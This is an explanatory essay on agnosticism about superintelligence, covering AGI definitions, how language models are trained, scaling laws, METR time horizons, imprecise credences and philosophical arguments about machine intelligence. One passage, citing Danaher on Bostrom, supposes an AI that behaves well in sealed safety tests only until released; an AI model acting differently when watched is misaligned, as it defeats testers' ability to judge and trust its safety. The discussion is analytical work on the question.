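# Agnosticism about superintelligence: whether current machine learning can produce it, and why the attempt matters either way

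## Superintelligence, artificial general intelligence and today's methods

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain, including mathematics, engineering, planning, persuasion and judgement. No publicly known system meets that description. Several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, name it as a goal. Experts disagree about whether anyone can build it, whether current methods would be enough, and how long it might take. An agnostic about superintelligence suspends judgement on at least one of those questions. Some agnostics nevertheless think the attempt matters, either because sustained effort makes success more likely or because the attempt can do harm even if it fails.

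As of December 2026, recent public models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In the same year, AI systems found proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. Public models remain weaker than people at much of the work that calls for judgement.

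### What the two terms mean

In a widely used definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), a superintelligence is a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom deliberately leaves open how such a mind works and whether it is conscious. He also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, such as chess programs, which far outdo people in one field but are useless outside it. Without that qualifier, "superintelligence" means the broad kind.

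Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, though other writers define it differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at roughly the intelligence of the median human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. The study also describes a much stricter definition used by some forecasters, which requires AI to equal or beat the top human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is wide under the median-human definition but very small under the strict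 one.

Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems no living mathematician can prove, but that cannot learn a new job over several months, the way a trainee accountant learns a firm's clients, software and unwritten rules. Whether it counts as AGI depends largely on whether the definition is based on what an AI can do out of the box or what it can learn to do, a distinction Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

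- Under the OpenAI charter's wording the answer is unclear. It depends on how much paid work a newcomer could do well on the first day, and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the charter does not settle which tasks count or what "most" means.
- Under the scheme of Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, the system fails, because a general system has to be able to learn new skills.
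- Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains and add up a score. The theorem-prover would do very well in mathematics and badly in long-term memory, so it would get part marks. (In 2025 they gave GPT-5 57 percent, with long-term memory among its worst deficits.)
- In Bostrom's vocabulary it is a domain-specific superintelligence.

If AGI means matching skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, the system is not AGI, because many of the jobs that make up that work take people months to learn. It is then not a superintelligence in the broad sense either, whatever it can prove. Two people who define AGI differently could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

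Researchers also disagree about whether existing systems count as AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, alongside voice assistants such as Siri, while Goldfeder and colleagues cite other researchers who claim that AGI has already arrived.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather drop the term "artificial general intelligence". They argue that human intelligence is not general. People are good at the tasks they evolved to do and cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, a great chess player by human standards, plays poorly compared with an ordinary computer. They propose to measure an AI by how fast it learns new tasks and how many it can learn. Their objection to the word "general" is fair, and speed of learning is useful to measure.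 But the objection does less to undermine the idea of superintelligence, which only requires comparing AI with people in the domains people care about. That comparison makes sense whether or not human intelligence is general.

### How current systems are made

"Current methods" here means large neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of data, train further with reinforcement learning, and run as agents with tools.

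A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the output is gibberish. During pretraining, software cuts an enormous collection of text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and feeds the network a stretch of them. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Images can go in too, once software has turned them into pieces that the network can process alongside words. The network learns things like grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, to the extent that they help with prediction.

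A pretrained network can continue a text, but this is not the same as solving a problem, so developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that they can score. For example, a model might write sixty-four different programs for an exercise with twenty automatic tests. If nine of the programs pass every test, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like those nine more probable. This works even if nobody knows how to write the program, as long as there is a way to recognise one that works.

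Much therefore depends on whether a task is *verifiable*, meaning that people or software can check the result quickly and reliably. Formal proofs and programs with tests are verifiable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, notes that developers can use anything that can be graded automatically for reinforcement learning. This method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to observe, as when choosing a new research direction.

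In the last step, after training, an ordinary program called a "scaffold" connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and runs a loop. The model writes an instruction, the program carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model writes the next instruction. The combined system is called an agent. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but its parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, even over three months on a project. This makes the example of a theorem-prover that cannot learn a job less contrived than it may sound.

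### Scaling

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters while leaving the basic method alone. Researchers take it seriously because the returns have been fairly regular. The standard finding, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 with later refinements by Hoffmann and colleagues, is that a model's prediction error falls as a power law in the resources that go into it. In the simplest form,

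$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting the next token, $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. With an illustrative $b$ of 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent, and halving the error would take about a million times as much.

That would be a serious obstacle if computing power were growing slowly, but the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, as Sarma and colleagues report. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months. The formula predicts a model's average error over text, but not which tasks a model with that error will be able to do.

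### The time horizon

Raw benchmark percentages are hard to interpret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a couple of years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposes a different measure, the AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the AI completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and records their times (for some tasks it has to make do with estimates). It then runs the AI agent on each task several times. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

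$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the AI succeeds, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h$, $p(t)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

For an invented model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives as the rough average on the original tasks, the curve looks like this:

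| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

Each horizon appears to the left of its success rate in the right-hand column. The 50% horizon is ten hours and the 80% horizon is two. The ratio between them, about five, depends only on $\beta$ and is larger when the curve is flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

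A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and METR found that among tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These horizons apply mostly to self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria. On tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

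The estimates are also rough. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for that Opus 4.5 figure ran from under two hours to over twenty. Jumps are also hard to compare. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

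It is also unclear what a very long time horizon would mean. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a person's job unaided for three years, or only that it can do so with the usual feedback from a manager, and METR says none of its tasks could distinguish between the two. So the time horizon measures progress on verifiable work fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether a machine could learn the accountant's job.

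### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about whether superintelligence is coming are often answering different questions. One is whether any machine, built by any method, could greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain. Another is whether current methods can get there with more scaling and ordinary refinements, but without a fundamentally new idea. A third is whether it will happen soon.

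Nobody can answer whether a capability will arrive "soon" without specifying a date and what counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it) from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The timing question here is about when the capability first exists.

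The answers constrain each other only a little. Anyone who thinks that current methods can produce superintelligence, or that it will arrive soon, must also think it is possible. But someone can expect it soon without thinking current methods are enough, because a person or an AI might find the missing idea in time. Even if current methods are enough, superintelligence might not arrive soon, because the necessary computing power might take half a century to build.

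This leaves room for someone to answer yes, unsure and no. A neuroscientist, for example, might answer yes on possibility because she regards the brain as a physical system that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, and sees no reason why it should be the best possible thinker. She might be unsure about method because she does not know whether networks of today's kind can be made to learn over months as people do, or whether enough scaling and good notes would make up for it if they can't. She might answer no on timing, if the deadline is 2032. If current methods suffice, she expects the work that is slow to check to hold them back past that date, and if they don't, someone has to find the new idea first and then make it work at scale. Her three answers are consistent, though any of them may be wrong.

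People go wrong when they use evidence about one question to answer another. A critic may be right that language models cannot learn a job over several months, but that is a limit of current methods and doesn't show that superintelligence is a fantasy. An enthusiast may be right that brains are only physical systems, which supports the view that superintelligence is possible but not the conclusion that it is close.

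## What it means to be agnostic about superintelligence

The neuroscientist who answered yes, unsure and no is agnostic only about whether current methods are enough. Agnosticism is always about a particular question, so "I'm agnostic about superintelligence" is incomplete until the speaker says whether she means its possibility, its methods or its timing.

### Withholding belief and disbelief

*The Varieties of Agnosticism* (Ferrari and Incurvati, 2021) defines an agnostic as someone who refrains from both believing and disbelieving an answer. The agnostic has to understand the question, consider it, and commit to neither side. Asked whether current methods can produce superintelligence, she answers "can't say". A denier answers "no", which is a belief and needs evidence like any other. Someone who has never thought about the question also lacks a belief either way, but she has no view on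 it and so isn't agnostic.

In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2024) argues that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, which makes it different from having no view, which she calls the "null state". Someone can suspend judgement about what the earth's core is made of without having heard of sulphur, so suspending judgement can't require a separate attitude to every possible answer. Likewise, an agnostic can suspend judgement about what today's AI lacks even if the answer turns out to be an idea that nobody has had yet.

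Friedman also makes a more disputed claim, that suspending judgement involves at least a mild interest in the answer. Friedman (2017) explains in *Why Suspend Judging?* that this doesn't require active investigation, only openness to information that bears on the question. Matthew McGrath, her opponent in the 2024 debate, imagines an employer who must decide whether to fire someone and expects better evidence next week. To avoid prejudging the case, the employer makes herself stop caring about it until then. McGrath thinks the employer is still suspending judgement, while Friedman thinks the employer has returned to the null state.

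Ferrari and Incurvati don't require an agnostic to be interested in the question. They count someone who just says "can't say" as an agnostic, but an "ungrounded" one, because she hasn't looked into it. A grounded agnostic has gathered at least some relevant evidence and found that it doesn't settle the question. Whoever is right about the definition, only grounded agnosticism is worth defending here, because someone who hasn't looked into the question can't tell us anything about AI by saying she doesn't know.

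An agnostic need not think her question unanswerable, though the word still carries that association. Thomas Huxley, who coined the modern term in 1869, thought the existence of God was forever unknowable, according to Evolving Thoughts' *On the Suspension of Belief and Disbelief*. Ferrari and Incurvati call agnostics who think their question unanswerable "pessimistic", those who expect further inquiry to settle it "optimistic", and those who can't say whether it will "hesitant". Pessimism makes sense about whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, but it is hard to defend about whether superintelligence will exist by 2036, because people will probably know by then. Building a superintelligence would show that it is possible, but no number of failures would show that it is impossible, since there would always be untried methods.

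### Why "can't say" is not 50 percent

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.5 can be a well-informed opinion, so it doesn't necessarily mean "can't say". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, which is good evidence that the chance of heads is a half. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. People might say "a half" for that one too, but only because they have no evidence favouring either side.

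An imprecise credence captures the difference by using a set of probabilities instead of one. The set works like a committee in which each member holds a single exact probability. Every member says 0.5 for the tested coin, while their answers for the untested coin range from 0 to 1. A person with a single credence must find at least one side of any bet acceptable, because one side's expected loss is the other's expected gain. A person with a range can decline both sides, which seems sensible when nobody has tested the coin.

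Defenders of single numbers reply that the coins differ in how far new evidence moves the number. If all biases of the untested coin start out equally likely, one toss that lands heads raises the credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3, while the credence for the tested coin barely changes. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga acknowledges that on some evidence any very precise degree of belief looks like a mistake, even for an agent with unlimited computing power, but he argues that ranges lead to bad choices. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets on the untested coin, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, yet someone with a 0-to-1 range seems free to refuse both. Critics answered that at least one decision rule for ranges forbids refusing both, and Elga has acknowledged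 this.

The evidence on whether current methods can reach superintelligence is more like the untested coin than the tested one, so a range of credences suits it better than a single number. The range models agnosticism but doesn't define it. Some philosophers define suspended judgement as a middling credence, say between 1/3 and 2/3, which would mean that nobody could be agnostic about a claim they gave a 10 percent chance. Friedman rejects both that view and the broader one that suspension is any precise credence between 0 and 1. She argues that evidence can sometimes require a credence of 0 while still permitting a person to suspend judgement. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that her argument relies on two different notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence.

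### Williams's responsible sceptic

A person can also doubt that superintelligence is near without denying it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the writer Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Its target is a set of three claims that he names the "superintelligence perspective":

- Within a few years AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI, and the resulting feedback loop will greatly speed up progress.
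- This will quickly produce superintelligence.
- The world will change radically soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade.

Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. For example, "AI will do a growing share of AI research" is a claim about direction, and adding "and most of it within a few years" makes it a claim about speed too. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to speed and scale, not to direction. If those arguments are right, the feedback loop may turn out slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the social changes more gradual.

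A sceptic about superintelligence can still accept that AI may transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity, but the "normal" technologies they compare it to include electricity and the internet. Williams names Narayanan as a responsible sceptic.

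Williams also says sceptics must allow that the other side might be right, because he knows of no decisive argument against its view. Well-informed people hold that view, and trends support it. For example, the time horizon of leading AI systems on certain software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three to four months since 2024. Williams adds that the possibility that the other side is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

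Williams leans towards "no" on speed and scale, so he is not strictly an agnostic about them. He is closer to a believer on whether machines could ever match human abilities. He says a responsible sceptic does not assume that those abilities rest on a mysterious mechanism that no machine could copy. Like an agnostic, he does not think that doubting a claim disproves it.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

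In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" about existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) rather than about superintelligence. He has no doubt that AI is a transformational technology, but he argues that nobody can foresee where such technologies lead, just as nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would bring. He regards every specific scenario as "pretty unlikely", and he thinks people who argue at length about catastrophe are talking themselves into an illusion of predictability. He concludes that society should "take the plunge".

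Someone who calls every scenario unlikely is not withholding judgement. Almost any future looks unlikely when described in enough detail, but small probabilities add up. If there were thirty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 30 percent.

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accuses Cowen of treating uncertainty as if it were safety. It points out that when people have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. This is a good objection to anyone who argues from uncertainty alone that we should carry on. It is a little unfair to Cowen, who gives other reasons for going ahead: the long period of stability is ending anyway, AI could help with other existential risks, and waiting might mean getting a Chinese version of the technology instead. But these are predictions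 too, and so is his view that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. If radical uncertainty rules out forecasts of disaster, it ought to rule out his optimistic forecast as well.

### Possible for all we know, and possible in fact

When Williams says that the enthusiasts might be right, he means that nobody has shown them to be wrong, not that superintelligence is actually possible. For example, Williams mentions that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Until then, the hypothesis might have been false for all anyone knew, even though a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise.

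"Superintelligence is possible, for all we know" is a statement about human knowledge, and it is true as long as nobody has ruled superintelligence out. "Superintelligence is impossible, for all we know" can be true at the same time. "Superintelligence is possible in fact" is a statement about physics and engineering, and not having ruled superintelligence out is no evidence for it.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher points out that appeals to what may be true for all we know can also keep evidence from counting. Sceptical theists are religious philosophers who say that, for all humans know, apparently pointless suffering serves some greater good beyond their understanding. Danaher sees the same reasoning in Nick Bostrom's treatment of safety testing. If an AI behaves well in repeated tests in a sealed environment, then for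 all the testers know, it may be behaving well only until they let it out. The worry is reasonable, but in its strongest form it implies that no amount of good behaviour could count as evidence of safety. Danaher is sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, but he wants the debate to settle what standard a claim about possibility has to meet.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how an agnostic might reason. Suppose she asks how likely it is that current methods will produce superintelligence within ten years, and holds these credences:

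- that superintelligence is possible in fact: 0.95
- that current methods can reach it, if it is possible: 0.2 to 0.7
- that they will do so within ten years, if they can: 0.2 to 0.6

Multiplying the low ends gives 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.399. Her credence therefore runs from about 4 percent to about 40 percent.

She can conclude that the outcome is less likely than not, since even the most optimistic member of her committee puts it at 40 percent, but that it is not negligible, since the most pessimistic member gives it about 4 percent. She should not report the midpoint, 22 percent, as her estimate, because nothing in her evidence favours the middle. She also should not quote only the end that suits her, as a critic might quote 4 percent and an enthusiast 40 percent. What she should do depends on the stakes and a decision rule as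 well as on the range.

The range also excludes superintelligence produced by a new method. Each committee member's probability of superintelligence within ten years by *any* method must therefore be at least as high as their figure here, and could be much higher.

The list uses the word "if" because the credences can be multiplied only when each one is conditional on the previous line. If someone has a credence of 0.7 that current methods can reach superintelligence and 0.6 that it will arrive within ten years by some method, but doesn't know how the two claims are related, she can conclude only that the probability of both lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

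The calculation also shows which arguments are worth having. This table gives the range after she changes one credence and leaves the others alone:

| Change in her credences | Resulting range |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 40% |
| Possibility rises to 1 | 4% to 42% |
| Current methods: settles at 0.7 | 13% to 40% |
| Current methods: settles at 0.2 | 4% to 11% |
| Ten years: settles at 0.6 | 11% to 40% |
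| Ten years: settles at 0.2 | 4% to 13% |

Her answer would hardly change even if she were certain that superintelligence is possible. Given these credences, almost all her uncertainty is about methods and timing.

### Is agnosticism an evasion?

A critic might say that an agnostic can absorb any result. If AI improves, she can't say, and if it stalls, she still can't say. For one kind of agnostic this is literally true. When the evidence is $k$ times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, a credence of $p$ becomes

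$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

New evidence doesn't change a credence of 0 or 1, so someone whose range runs from 0 to 1 will still have that range whatever she learns. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some of them conclude that such a range is never a legitimate state of belief.

Evidence does move a narrower range. Suppose a company uses current methods to build an AI that does learn the accountant's job, and suppose this is four times as likely if current methods can reach superintelligence as if they can't. The agnostic's 0.2 to 0.7 becomes 0.5 to 0.9. Even if her views on timing don't change, her overall range rises to roughly 10 to 51 percent. Suppose instead that several more years of scaling bring no progress on that kind of learning, and that this is four times as likely if current methods can't reach superintelligence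 as if they can. Her 0.2 to 0.7 then falls to about 0.06 to 0.37.

Agnosticism is not an evasion if the agnostic can say in advance what evidence would change her view, and by roughly how much. Many people who call themselves agnostic probably can't, and the critic is right that they are evading the question. Some may respond to every result with Danaher's blocking move, saying that for all we know there is a hidden obstacle, or that for all we know the missing idea is a month away.

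### Do extraordinary claims deserve disbelief?

Another critic would say that agnosticism is too generous, an argument Williams calls "default scepticism". Crazy things rarely happen, extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. People don't suspend judgement about every prophecy of upheaval, and this critic would see no reason to make an exception for this one.

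The principle is sound, but it only sets a starting credence. If someone gives a claim one chance in a thousand and then sees evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, their credence should rise to about 9 percent. People can also misjudge which claims are extraordinary. Williams notes that in 2022, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

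Default scepticism is a strong reason to assign a low probability to the claim that a feedback loop, superintelligence and a transformed world will all arrive within a few years. That claim is extraordinary, and it can be no more probable than its least probable part. Default scepticism is a much weaker reason to doubt that current methods could eventually produce superintelligence, because that claim has no deadline and doesn't require unprecedented economic change.

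The agnostic in the example can accept much of this. If default scepticism leads her to cut her credence on timing from 0.2–0.6 to 0.05–0.3, her overall range falls to between 1 and 20 percent. She may be right to concede this much, but a range that still reaches 20 percent gives her no grounds for outright disbelief.

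## Whether a machine could in principle exceed human intelligence

The agnostic in the worked example gave a credence of 0.95 to the claim that superintelligence is possible. That is a confident number for something nobody has built. The usual case for it starts from the brain:

- Human intelligence comes from a physical system.
- A computer can reproduce what matters in that system closely enough.
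- People can build computers big enough to do so.
- So a machine can match human intelligence.

A further argument is then needed to get from matching people to greatly exceeding them.

### From brains to machines

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends a version of this argument based on brain emulation, simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, as every other organ appears to be, in the sense that its parts and their interactions obey laws. If computers can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as anyone likes, they can simulate a brain.

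Nobody knows how closely a computer would have to simulate a brain to reproduce its intelligence, so nobody knows how big the computer would have to be. The exact state of every atom can't matter, because people stay intelligent while their brains lose cells, change temperature and absorb caffeine. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. That compounds to roughly a forty-billion-fold improvement. The necessary processing can fit inside a skull, since the brain does it there, although a digital machine might need far more energy to do the same work.

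Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too, and faster. This argument doesn't depend on copying anything. An opponent can reply that evolution needed enormous luck. This is hard to rule out, because any species able to ask the question must have evolved on a planet where that luck occurred, however rare such planets are. But people wouldn't need the same luck, since they already have human intelligence to study.

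Both arguments support the claim that a suitable machine could exist, but an engineer would learn very little from either about how to design one.

### From matching to exceeding

Chalmers writes "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he suggests might be as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. To get from human-level AI to AI+, he relies on *extendible* methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers can improve the algorithm and train for longer. Biological reproduction isn't, because, as he points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation on its own isn't either, because a more accurate emulation of an ordinary person would be no more intelligent than that person.

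Someone could reject this step by arguing that humans are already at the upper limit, either of all possible intelligence or of what humans can create. Chalmers can't rule that out, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach such a limit. His step from AI+ to AI++ relies on recursive self-improvement, and he accepts that diminishing returns might stop it.

*From AGI to ASI* emphasises advantages that software has over brains and that grow with computing power. Software can run faster, take in several books in seconds and hold much more in working memory. Its owners can move it to better hardware and copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Identical copies can also pool what they learn.

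Suppose a company has software that works exactly as well as one good human expert but ten times as fast, and the company can afford 10,000 copies. In one year the copies would do 100,000 expert-years of work, as much as 10,000 people would do in a decade. That amount of work is close to the bar *From AGI to ASI* sets for superintelligence, which is to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. If one copy learned an accountant's job, the company could give that knowledge to the other 9,999.

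Chalmers, however, reasonably stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre chess player would probably still lose to Magnus Carlsen. Extra copies also do little for work limited by physical processes, such as an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow. Speed and copying could let a machine far outperform people at work that divides easily into parts, such as checking a large program for faults. But for a machine to greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every domain, each copy would also have to think better, which extendible methods might make possible.

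A superintelligence would still face limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, computation takes energy, and no program can work out in every case whether another program will ever stop. But these limits apply to people too, and none of them caps intelligence at the human level. *From AGI to ASI* concludes that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AIs count. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning looks sound if human-level AI is possible.

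### What the sceptics deny

Some people deny that the brain is wholly physical. If something nonphysical, such as consciousness, changes what the brain does, simulating the physical part might not be enough to reproduce human intelligence. Chalmers sees little evidence for such an effect but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

Others accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer can reproduce it. Gödel's theorem implies that no consistent set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check will yield every truth of arithmetic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this that human minds surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build devices that exploit the same processes. Hubert Dreyfus objected that brains don't work by following symbolic rules, but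 neural networks don't work that way either.

John Searle and Ned Block argue that a machine could behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. That definition seems right for this question, because a machine that outperformed every scientist would transform science whether or not it understood anything.

Two more recent denials leave the listed premises unchallenged and dispute an assumption missing from the list, namely that someone can find the right program. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of the mind good enough to run on a computer. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data.

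| Denial | What it would show if sound |
|---|---|
| The mind is partly nonphysical | Impossibility, unless people can create the nonphysical part as well |
| Thought is not algorithmic | A limit on ordinary computers, but not on every artificial device |
| Behaviour is not enough for a mind | Nothing about what machines can do |
| Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind | Impossibility for any computer |
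| Learning human-like behaviour is intractable | Impracticability, and only for one route |
| Intelligence is not a single scale | A limit on how people can state the conclusion |

### Can mathematics model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in a 2022 book. The University at Buffalo's press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), reported their view that nobody can engineer a machine to rival a crow's cognitive performance.

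They are materialists and accept that the brain is physical. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, but that people and their surroundings are "complex systems", which keep evolving, exchange energy with their environment and have no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce the systems' behavior.

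The formal core of the argument is about *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that lacks this property, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average growth factor across all players and the growth factor for one player over time are

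$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

Average wealth therefore grows by 5 percent a round, while the typical player loses about 5 percent. After a hundred rounds, a typical player who began with $100 has about 50 cents. The expected amount is over $13,000 because a few very lucky players would hold nearly all the money.

Machine learning depends on a related kind of regularity. Training makes a model's average error small on a sample of cases, but statistical theory guarantees a similarly small error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the sample. Human life keeps producing new kinds of cases, so the guarantee doesn't hold, and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

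The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a machine must fail, since people have no guarantee either. A doctor in the first weeks of an unfamiliar epidemic has only past experience to go on, but copes, imperfectly, because some of it still applies. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. On their account, then, at least one physical system manages this without a mathematical model of everything around it. They would need a separate reason why no artificial system could do the same.

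Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections. One is based on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They reply that the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and that it applies to fixed functions while the world keeps changing. They are right that the theorem doesn't settle whether a machine could exceed human intelligence.

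The other objection appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer (a quantum one, in the physicist David Deutsch's version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture about physics that nobody could use in practice. To simulate a brain this way, someone would have to specify the state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings. Even then, they say, the simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of one brain, not provide a predictive model of an open environment.

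Their point about measurement is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to reproducing only what matters. They think that the whole system matters, and they cite how much intoxication damages thinking, but a drunk mathematician can still do mathematics that other animals can't. They also concede more than they seem to intend with their point about the single trajectory. A simulation that followed one trajectory of one person's brain would talk, plan and learn as well as that person, which is all that matching human intelligence requires. Building an intelligent machine also doesn't require a model of the brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without one, and developers who train neural networks don't use one either.

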